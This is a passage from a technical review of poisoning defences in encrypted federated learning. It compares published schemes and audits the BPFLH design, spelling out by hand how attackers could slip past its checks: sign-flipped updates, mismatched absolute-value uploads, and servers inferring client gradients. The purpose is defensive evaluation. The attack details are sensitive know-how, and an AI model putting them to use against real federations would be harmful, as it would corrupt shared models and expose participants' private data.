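Chen and colleagues ran the most informative experiments for these schemes because they covered three attacks, three proportions of attackers, and both plaintext and encrypted runs. They compared plain averaging, ShieldFL's rule and a modified version of FLAME. The results below are percentages from the plaintext runs with 12 attackers among 30 clients. The activity data comes from the phones of 30 people, one per client, so it is naturally non-IID.

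| Data and rule | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, random noise | Accuracy, label flipping | Accuracy, backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, averaging | 95.3 | 7.2 | 88.5 | 95.5 | 99.3 |
| Digits, ShieldFL | 93.4 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 94.7 | 52.1 |
| Digits, modified FLAME | 95.0 | 94.6 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 16.7 |
| Activities, averaging | 94.9 | 24.0 | 62.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |
| Activities, ShieldFL | 94.5 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 80.8 | 42.3 |
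| Activities, modified FLAME | 93.7 | 89.6 | 93.5 | 88.6 | 20.5 |

ShieldFL's rule handled noise and label flipping well, but the backdoor still worked about half the time on digits. Its success rate was only 13.9 per cent with 3 attackers and rose to 37.3 per cent with 9. A test with at most 10 per cent attackers would have missed the problem.

In this scaling attack, the attackers copied a fifth of their training examples, set every twentieth input to 0 as the trigger, gave the copies the label 2 and enlarged the resulting update. ShieldFL is supposed to reject updates whose length isn't 1. Chen and colleagues don't say whether that check was active, so the result may reflect the weakness of the weights, a missing length check or both.

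Modified FLAME did better, perhaps much better than the table shows. A model with no backdoor might already give the target answer about 10 per cent of the time when choosing among ten digits, or 17 per cent among six activities. Chen and colleagues don't report that rate, so readers can't tell how much of FLAME's 16.7 and 20.5 per cent is due to the attack.

Apart from an obvious misprint, every encrypted result was within half a percentage point of its plaintext counterpart, some higher and some lower. The errors that CKKS adds are therefore no reason to expect worse detection, at least for small models and a scaling factor of 2<sup>40</sup>.

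There is less evidence for the other schemes. Qin and colleagues report accuracy comparable to ordinary training with up to 40 per cent malicious clients. Zhang and colleagues tested FLAME, FoolsGold, Multi-Krum and a similar rule called FABA on four public datasets, and found that compressed versions of these rules resisted attacks almost as well as the originals. That is good evidence about the effect of compression, but a compressed rule also misses any attacks that the original misses.

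Wu and colleagues say experiments show that their repaired scheme defends against poisoning, but the main text of their preprint has no experiments section. The conclusion directly follows the complexity formulas. The table of notation defines a share of malicious users and a Dirichlet parameter, which such an experiment would vary. Without the results, the benefit of their credit scores is plausible but not demonstrated.

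*FheFL* (2023), which weights encrypted models by distance, reports an average success rate of only 0.13 per cent for label-flipping attacks on digits. This is little evidence that the weighting works, because an update trained on wrong labels can have an ordinary length, and FheFL then treats it much as plain averaging would. In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, 40 per cent of clients poisoned a quarter of their examples, and accuracy under plain averaging fell by only 0.81 percentage points for spam detection and 1.21 for Android malware detection. To show that a defence works, a test should therefore include at least one attack that ruins plain averaging.

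### Honest clients with unusual data

When clients' data differs, the cosines of honest clients fall and spread out until they overlap with the attackers'. Suppose 27 honest hospitals have cosines with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and 3 attackers have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If both follow a normal distribution, excluding every client below 0.2 removes 84 per cent of the attackers and 25 per cent of the honest hospitals. About seven honest hospitals are then excluded along with two or three attackers, so nearly three-quarters of the exclusions are mistakes. Lowering the threshold to 0 keeps almost every honest hospital but removes only 16 per cent of the attackers.

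The mistakes also affect some clients more than others. In a federation of general hospitals, a children's hospital's updates may fall below the threshold in every round, and the final model will then work badly for children. This would barely change average accuracy, so a test should report each client's weight and the accuracy on each client's own data.

Data that differs between clients (non-IID data) strengthens some attacks and weakens others. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reports results averaged over many defences. On digits with FedSGD, moving from IID to non-IID data raised the success of label flipping from 21.1 to 39.2 per cent. For BadNets, a backdoor with a fixed pattern as its trigger, success rose from 50.1 to 89.8 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 96.7 to 94.1 per cent. But success fell from 45.1 to 18.4 per cent for a backdoor whose trigger the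 attackers split among several clients. A defence tested against only one of these attacks could therefore look robust or useless on non-IID data, depending on the attack.

The usual remedies for the problem are soft weights, credit over time and clustering. On Chen and colleagues' activity data without attackers, ShieldFL's soft weights scored 0.4 percentage points lower than plain averaging, while modified FLAME, which uses clustering to discard whole clients, scored 1.2 points lower. But the backdoor succeeded about twice as often under soft weights as under modified FLAME. One dataset can't settle the matter, though the results fit the obvious trade-off that a rule more lenient toward unusual clients is also more lenient toward attackers.

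The benefit of giving clients credit over time is harder to isolate because systems combine it with other changes. Che and colleagues tested a filter that uses cosine similarity and a moving average of past scores. When attackers relabelled dogs as cats, the filter reduced the attack's success rate from 47.1 to 33.1 per cent, but the researchers didn't test the filter without the moving average.

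*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) does not inspect individual updates, so it works with ordinary secure aggregation. Instead, it recovers after a bad round and selects later participants by reputation. With 11 honest clients and one that sent random noise, accuracy came close to 80 per cent, about the same as with the trimmed mean, while the median reached only about 60. The attack was crude and came from a single client, but the result is a good baseline because an encrypted cosine check has to do clearly better to justify the extra computation.

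### Attackers who know the rule

Published defences tend to do well against attacks that predate them. In an adaptive test, the attackers know the defence's rule before they choose their attack. Against a cosine check, the attackers should at least try the 45-degree push, the decoy against ShieldFL's rule, a small shared shift with different values of *z*, and waiting to attack until they have built up trust.

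Tests should also include attacks that try to do moderate damage. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) introduces FedSA, an attack that aims for a particular accuracy instead of the lowest possible one. FedSA uses a technique from control engineering that keeps a machine near a set point by continually correcting the error. In one test, the attackers aimed for 85 per cent accuracy and came within 3.46 percentage points of it against FLTrust and within 2 points against every other aggregation rule.

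On the CIFAR-10 photos, the FedSA attack missed a target accuracy of 60 per cent by an average of 2.18 percentage points across the defences. With a target of 10 per cent, the accuracy of random guessing, it missed by 4.56 points. FLTrust was somewhat harder to control in the first test, but the defences as a group didn't stop the attack.

A model stuck at 60 per cent accuracy may be more dangerous than one at 10 per cent, because its owners could blame the data or the training settings and deploy it anyway. To see how much accuracy the attack had removed, they would need a matching run without attackers. In a real federation they can't be sure that a run has no attackers, because nobody knows which clients are honest.

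### Why the check may fail late in training

Che and colleagues argue that defences based on distance or direction fail as the model converges, a problem they call late-stage failure. Early in training, honest clients' updates point in similar directions. Later, there is little left to learn, and the average update shrinks towards random noise. Attackers can then send equally small updates whose cosine similarities to the average overlap with those of honest updates.

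This happens when the part of the update that honest clients share becomes small compared with their individual parts. In the earlier model, the honest cosine falls from 0.71 to 0.1 when *m* drops to a tenth of *b*. Small updates alone wouldn't cause this, because a cosine ignores length.

Che and colleagues conclude that near convergence, honest and malicious clients each have about a 50 per cent chance of a negative cosine with the average, which isn't quite right if the average includes the client's own update. Suppose ten clients send independent random vectors of equal length. Each vector makes up a tenth of the average, so its cosine with the average is about 1/√10, or 0.32. In a large model, the cosines all stay close to that value, so a rule that rejects updates with negative cosines would reject none.

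The overlap can even turn into an advantage for the attackers. If two of the ten send the same vector, their cosines with the average rise to 0.58 and the honest clients' fall to 0.29. The choice of reference therefore matters a great deal late in training. These are hand calculations for honest updates that are pure noise:

| Reference | Honest clients | Two attackers who always send the same vector |
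|---|---|---|
| Average of this round | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Previous global update | About 0 | 0.58 |
| Root dataset | About 0 | About 0, unless they can predict the reference |
| All pairs | About 0 with everyone | 1 with each other |

The previous global update is the worst choice here because it still contains the attackers' vector from the last round but is unrelated to the honest clients' new noise. FLTrust's weighting would give the attackers almost all of the weight. ShieldFL's rule would pick an honest client's update as the suspected poison and weight the others about equally, so the attackers' share would rise only from 20 to about 22 per cent.

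A root dataset avoids this feedback because the attackers contribute nothing to it. But once the model fits the root examples, the reference is mostly noise too. FLTrust then sets about half of the honest clients' weights to 0 at random, though its rescaling still limits the harm.

Comparing all pairs of updates would immediately expose two attackers who send identical ones. They could hide by each adding their own random vector to the shared update. If that vector is three times as long as the shared update, the cosine between their updates drops to 0.1.

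Attackers also face a constraint missing from this argument. Updates indistinguishable from random noise average out over many rounds and do no harm, so attackers must push in a consistent direction to maintain a backdoor. Over 25 rounds, the independent noise in an honest client's updates adds up to about 5 times its length in one round, while a constant push adds up to 25 times. A server could therefore compare each client with its own past updates, which it can add up under encryption. But an honest client with unusual data may also push the same way every round. For example, two hospitals might keep sending (1, 0) and (−1, 0) after the average has reached zero, and this check would again penalise them for having different data.

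### What the late-stage experiments found

Che and colleagues tested their argument on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, two of which relabelled dogs as cats. They trained a small image model for 50 rounds and averaged the results over the last 30.

| Rule | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on dogs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 60.5 | 19.5 | 47.1 |
| FLTrust | 62.4 | 19.9 | 50.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 61.1 | 27.6 | 42.0 |
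| Trimmed mean | 62.4 | 31.3 | 37.8 |
| Median | 60.5 | 28.0 | 34.8 |
| Cosine and last-layer filters | 61.3 | 35.8 | 33.1 |
| Secure-CHG | 60.5 | 49.9 | 18.8 |

FLTrust had the highest overall accuracy (62.40 per cent, just above the trimmed mean's 62.35) and the highest attack success rate in this table. Choosing a defence by accuracy alone would therefore have meant choosing FLTrust, which did nothing against the attack.

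The results show that FLTrust failed here, but they don't establish that convergence was the reason. Mislabelling one class in ten may leave the poisoned updates with a high cosine from the first round. Che and colleagues don't describe FLTrust's root dataset, and they plot the positions of the updates rather than their cosines. Their clearest evidence of a change over time is that the protection from Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates, collapsed after about 20 rounds. However, Multi-Krum relies on distances, not cosines. A direct test would start the same attack in round 1 and in round 30 and plot both groups' cosines throughout.

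### Adding the training loss

Secure-CHG, the remedy Che and colleagues propose, also has each client report the current model's loss on its own data. Honest clients' losses should fall as training succeeds, while an attacker's loss should stay high because its poisoned examples conflict with everyone else's data. The server multiplies each client's last-layer gradient by the reported loss and uses the result to estimate how much the client contributes.

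The estimate is a Shapley value, a concept from game theory that measures how much a group's score changes when one member joins, averaged over all the groups the member could join. Computing this directly for ten clients would require scoring 2<sup>10</sup> groups, but Che and colleagues derive a formula that avoids listing them.

Early in training, the server also removes clients whose cosine similarity with the average is negative and those whose last-layer trust scores are in the lowest quarter. Once the loss starts improving more slowly, the server uses only the contribution score.

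The combination cut the success of the dog attack by more than half. On images of steel defects, success fell from 40.8 to 24.9 per cent. For a backdoor with a 3 × 3 pixel trigger, it fell from 23.4 to 9.4 per cent, compared with 20.3 per cent for the trimmed mean and 23.0 per cent for FoolsGold. Some of the remaining errors in the dog attack may not be due to the attackers, because image models often confuse dogs with cats anyway. Che and colleagues give no rates for a clean model.

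Without the early filters, the contribution score let the dog attack succeed 67.3 per cent of the time, worse than no defence, and accuracy on dogs fell to almost zero. The switch that turns the filters off is therefore a weak point, because a single slow round early on could turn them off for good. The switch happens as soon as one round's improvement is less than half the recent average, and it reverses only if the loss jumps by more than 0.1 in a round.

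The filters also remove honest clients. Removing the lowest quarter every round excludes about three clients out of ten, whether or not anyone is attacking. With two attackers, at least one honest client is removed each time. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the loss has a similar bias, because an honest client with rare or difficult data also has a high loss, and they leave this to future work.

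Secure-CHG works on unencrypted updates, but its formula needs only inner products and squared lengths, which two servers could compute under CKKS for the last layer alone. A harder problem is that clients report their own losses, so an attacker can measure its loss on clean data or invent a low number. It can also send an honest last-layer gradient for the score and a poisoned update for the average, since nothing checks that the two match. The experiments test neither attack. Che and colleagues suggest adding zero-knowledge proofs later, but an attacker who had to prove it computed its loss correctly could still choose which examples to compute it on.

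## A worked audit of a scheme published in 2026

Honest clients with unusual data often score badly on a cosine check. *BPFLH* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cosine with a measure from ecology to try to fix this. It keeps CKKS encryption and two non-colluding servers, so an assessor can ask the same questions about it as about the cosine designs.

### How BPFLH works

Zhu and colleagues give the example of a heart hospital and an orthopaedic hospital. The hospitals treat different patients, so their gradients differ in many entries even though neither is attacking. Cosine similarity or a distance measure reduces the comparison to one overall difference, which Zhu and colleagues argue makes such hospitals look malicious.

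Their replacement is the Bray–Curtis dissimilarity, which two ecologists introduced in 1957 to compare the species in different stretches of forest. Species counts can't be negative, so BPFLH uses absolute values:

BC(*a*, *b*) = Σ | |*a<sub>k</sub>*| − |*b<sub>k</sub>*| | / Σ (|*a<sub>k</sub>*| + |*b<sub>k</sub>*|)

The result is 0 if all the absolute values match and at most 1. For (3, −4) and (1, −10), it is (2 + 6) / 18 = 0.44. A round works like this:

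1. Each client encrypts its gradient and, separately, the gradient's absolute values. It sends both to the aggregation server.
2. For every pair of clients, the aggregation server subtracts one encrypted vector of absolute values from the other. It multiplies the difference by a positive random number and sends it to the decryption server, which holds the secret key.
3. The decryption server decrypts the masked difference and returns the sign of each entry.
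4. The aggregation server uses the signs to make every entry of the unmasked difference positive, still under encryption. It then computes the encrypted numerator and denominator.
5. The decryption server decrypts these two totals and divides them.
6. The aggregation server averages each client's dissimilarity to all the others. It excludes clients whose average exceeds the median plus *m* standard deviations, where *m* is between 0 and 1.
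7. Excluded clients lose reputation. A client that exceeds the threshold when its reputation is already negative has to leave the federation.
8. The aggregation server adds up the remaining encrypted gradients, and the decryption server decrypts the total for the clients.

The design needs no root dataset, and it avoids the long polynomial for the sign function. Zhu and colleagues tested it with 100 clients over 100 rounds, using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2 for the non-IID runs. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of a small image network with non-IID data and 30 malicious clients:

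| Rule | Digits, label flipping | Digits, model poisoning | CIFAR-10, label flipping | CIFAR-10, model poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 63.63 | 18.36 | 40.72 | 11.31 |
| Trimmed mean | 93.03 | 97.05 | 51.89 | 54.30 |
| FLTrust | 94.21 | 93.45 | 53.20 | 51.72 |
| ShieldFL | 93.46 | 95.85 | 52.47 | 54.03 |
| CoS-HFL | 95.15 | 95.31 | 56.84 | 55.01 |
| BPFLH | 97.20 | 97.34 | 59.58 | 59.02 |

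CoS-HFL is an earlier scheme that combines cosine similarity with differential privacy. BPFLH came first in all four columns, and on CIFAR-10 it stayed within two percentage points of the 60.67 per cent it reached without attackers. CoS-HFL beat it in one IID test, by 59.31 to 59.26. BPFLH's result for the digit setting with label flipping is 97.20 per cent in this comparison but 98.55 in a separate comparison with plain averaging, and the difference is unexplained.

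The problems below follow from the published equations by hand calculation. Nobody appears to have run these attacks on BPFLH's software.

### An update and its opposite score the same

Suppose an honest client would send (3, −4), and an attacker sends (−3, 4). Both have the absolute values (3, 4), so their dissimilarity is 0 / 14 = 0, even though their cosine similarity is −25 / 25 = −1. An attacker can therefore reverse every sign in its honest update without changing its score.

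The problem also affects vectors that are not exact opposites. If the entries of two long updates are normally distributed around zero with the same spread, and the cosine is *c*, the dissimilarity is about

BC = (√(1 + *c*) + √(1 − *c*)) / √2 − 1

Swapping *c* for −*c* changes nothing. Cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 both give 0.37, and unrelated updates give 0.41.

Simple sign flipping does limited damage when clients have similar data. If 30 of 100 clients reverse their updates, the average shrinks to 40 per cent of its honest size but keeps its direction. *SpectralKrum* (2025) treats sign flipping as a baseline attack that slows learning.

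Attackers can do more when data is non-IID, which is the case BPFLH was designed for. Suppose 70 honest clients send updates of length 1 whose cosines with one another are 0.1. Their shared component has length 0.32, so together they push the model 22 units in the shared direction. Thirty attackers estimate that direction from the last global update, and each sends an update of length 1 pointing the opposite way. Together they push 30 units, so the model moves backwards. By the formula above, the honest clients' average dissimilarity is 0.41 and the attackers' is only 0.28, because the attackers' updates are identical. BPFLH would accept all the attackers' updates. FLTrust would give them no weight if its reference pointed in the honest direction.

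Zhu and colleagues prove that BPFLH resists Byzantine clients, but the proof assumes that harmful updates are much larger than honest ones. BPFLH does detect updates that large. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tests attackers who multiply an honest update by −2 or −10. The dissimilarity between the original update and the result is 0.33 for −2 and 0.82 for −10.

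The experiments probably tested large updates too. Zhu and colleagues describe model poisoning only as malicious changes to a trained model's parameters, but with IID digits and 10 attackers, the attack cut the accuracy of plain averaging from 98.78 to 61.57 per cent. Reversing the 10 attackers' updates would have shrunk the average to 80 per cent of its size, which could hardly have done that much damage. Label flipping may also produce large gradients, because wrong labels cause large errors once the model has learned something.

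A test with a sign-flipping attack would have exposed the problem. Such attacks are standard, and *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes two versions in its benchmark.

One repair is to use the difference between the signed values, |*a<sub>k</sub>* − *b<sub>k</sub>*|, in the numerator. The dissimilarity between (3, −4) and (−3, 4) then becomes 14 / 14 = 1. In the 100-client example, this would give the attackers worse scores than the honest clients only if there were at most 15 attackers. In a larger group, the attackers' similarity to one another would still outweigh their dissimilarity to the honest clients. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via QUBO-Based Client Selection on Quantum Annealers* (2026) combines cosine distance with ordinary distance, but it also compares pairs of clients, so stopping a large coordinated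 group would still require a trustworthy outside reference.

### The servers test one vector and add up another

BPFLH calculates each client's score from the encrypted absolute values, but it calculates the global update from the encrypted gradients. No step checks that the absolute values match the gradients. A client whose honest gradient is (3, −4) can upload (3, 4) as its absolute values and (−300, 400) as its gradient. It gets an honest client's score, and its poisoned gradient enters the global update at full size.

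This is worse than the sign problem because one client is enough to cause it, and a better metric would not help. The resilience proof assumes that both uploads come from the same gradient, so it doesn't address this problem.

The servers could prevent the attack by computing the absolute values themselves. The aggregation server would multiply each entry of the encrypted gradient by a different random factor, positive or negative, and the decryption server would return the signs of the products in encrypted form. The aggregation server would then correct for the signs of its factors and multiply the result by the encrypted gradient. This takes one exchange per client and halves the upload, although the encryption may have to support one more successive multiplication. Alternatively, the servers could use a random-vector check like AegisFL's to compare the squares of the two uploads, but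 they would also have to check that the supposed absolute values are not negative.

### What the decryption server can work out

The earlier updates have absolute values (3, 4) and (1, 10), so the difference is (2, −6). If the random multiplier is 5, the decryption server gets (10, −30). Zhu and colleagues argue that the server can't recover the difference without knowing the multiplier.

But the decryption server also decrypts the numerator, which is 2 + 6 = 8. The absolute values of the masked entries add up to 40, so the multiplier is 40 / 8 = 5, and the difference is (2, −6). The server can do this for every pair of clients while following the protocol.

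If one of the servers also knows one client's update, it can work out every client's absolute values. The threat model allows up to half the clients to be malicious, and the only collusion it rules out is between the servers. Wu and colleagues found a similar leak in ShieldFL, where knowing one update exposes the rest.

Even without a client's help, the server can estimate the absolute values well by treating the smallest of the 100 for each parameter as zero and measuring the others from there. If the clients' values are independent and normally distributed around zero, the smallest absolute value is only about 1.6 per cent of the average one.

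Absolute values can be enough to recover training data, because gradient inversion by division needs no signs if the inputs can't be negative, as with pixel brightness from 0 to 1. BPFLH's equations describe the single-gradient updates that this attack requires, but its experiments used five passes over the local data, which makes exact recovery harder. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division to recover exact tabular records from large batches, and can verify that each record is right. Its attack has the server tamper with the model, which BPFLH's threat model does not allow.

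In a small federation, the decryption server could recover the signs too, because it also sees the total. Suppose three clients' absolute values for one parameter are 3, 5 and 9, and the total is 7. Only 3 − 5 + 9 gives that total. With ten clients there are 1,024 combinations of signs per parameter, few enough to try, and usually only one should fit. With 100 clients there are far too many to try.

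Zhu and colleagues also give a simulation proof, which replaces the masked difference with random numbers that have the same signs. They claim that the decryption server could not notice the replacement. But multiplying a whole vector by one number preserves the ratios between its entries, and random numbers would not reproduce those ratios. In both (2, −6) and (10, −30), for example, the second entry is −3 times the first.

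Hiding the numerator would not be enough, because the difference between clients 1 and 3 must equal the difference between 1 and 2 plus the difference between 2 and 3. With enough entries, the server could use this constraint to find all the multipliers up to one common factor, which cancels in gradient inversion.

A better fix is to multiply each entry by its own random factor, positive or negative, and to multiply both the numerator and denominator by one further random number, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Zeros would still be visible, and large masked values would still suggest large differences. A comparison on secret shares, like the one Zhang and colleagues use, would avoid both leaks.

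### What the aggregation server can work out

The aggregation server receives the signs for every pair, so it can rank all the clients by absolute value at every parameter. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it harmless because the signs contain no gradient values.

The order can still reveal private information. In a model with one input per dictionary word, clients who typed a word rank above those who didn't. Malicious clients can also use the ranking to estimate honest clients' values. If 50 of them each fill their absolute-value upload with a different constant, the ranking places every honest entry in one of 51 known ranges. The decryption server could prevent this by encrypting the signs before returning them.

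The published protocol also doesn't round the global update or add noise to it before sending it to the clients. If one client passes the update back to the aggregation server, the server can use it with the matching ciphertext in Li and Micciancio's attack on the CKKS key. Zhu and colleagues' privacy proof does not cover this attack. Careful rounding or enough added noise would fix the problem, as it would for the decrypted scores.

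### The threshold can exclude honest clients

Zhu and colleagues recommend a small *m* but do not report its value, the reputation penalty or the starting reputation. If all clients are honest and their scores are normally distributed, the rule excludes 46 per cent of them each round when *m* is 0.1, and 16 per cent even when *m* is 1. Reputation never recovers, and with a starting reputation of 1 and a penalty of 0.1, a client's twelfth exclusion is permanent. At 46 per cent per round, the average client would reach that point after about 26 rounds, and a hospital excluded every round because its data are unusual could reach it after 12.

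Zhu and colleagues say the gradual penalty protects honest clients from misjudgement. The penalty delays honest clients' permanent removal, but they still miss every round in which they exceed the threshold.

The results without attackers are inconclusive. In 12 combinations of dataset, model and data split, BPFLH and plain averaging have the same accuracy to two decimals. This would be very unlikely if BPFLH had been excluding clients, so the filter may have been switched off or may have excluded nobody. In the comparisons with other defences, the two accuracies usually differ slightly.

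A larger *m* would protect honest clients, but attackers' extreme scores increase the standard deviation, which could then raise the threshold above those scores. The typical distance from the median is a safer measure of spread because a minority of extreme scores affects it much less. Clients should also be able to earn reputation back.

### The cost of comparing every pair

BPFLH compares every pair of clients, so 100 clients need 4,950 comparisons and 1,000 clients need 499,500. For each pair, the aggregation server sends a full-length encrypted difference and two encrypted totals. BPFLH uses the same ring dimension and scaling factor as AegisFL. If its ciphertexts are also 400 KiB, a model with 101,770 parameters would need 27 ciphertexts per pair, or about 51 GiB per round for 100 clients, compared with 1.9 GiB for the clients' uploads. Zhu and colleagues, however, attribute most of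 the traffic to the uploads and the final decryption. They tested efficiency on vectors of 10,000 entries.

The published method also multiplies ciphertexts three times per pair for each block of 4,096 entries. At the 2.8 milliseconds estimated earlier for one multiplication, this takes about 17 minutes per round on one core, excluding rotations and decryption. Two of the three ciphertext multiplications are unnecessary. One multiplies by an encrypted −1, although CKKS can subtract directly. The other multiplies by an encrypted mask that the aggregation server already knows, so the server could use the faster multiplication by an unencrypted value. The server could also sum each client's absolute values once instead of once per pair.

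These changes would reduce the computation but not the number of pairs. The random projections that sped up FLAME would not work directly, because they preserve lengths rather than sums of absolute differences. The outside reference that would stop a coordinated group would also cut the number of comparisons from 4,950 to 100.
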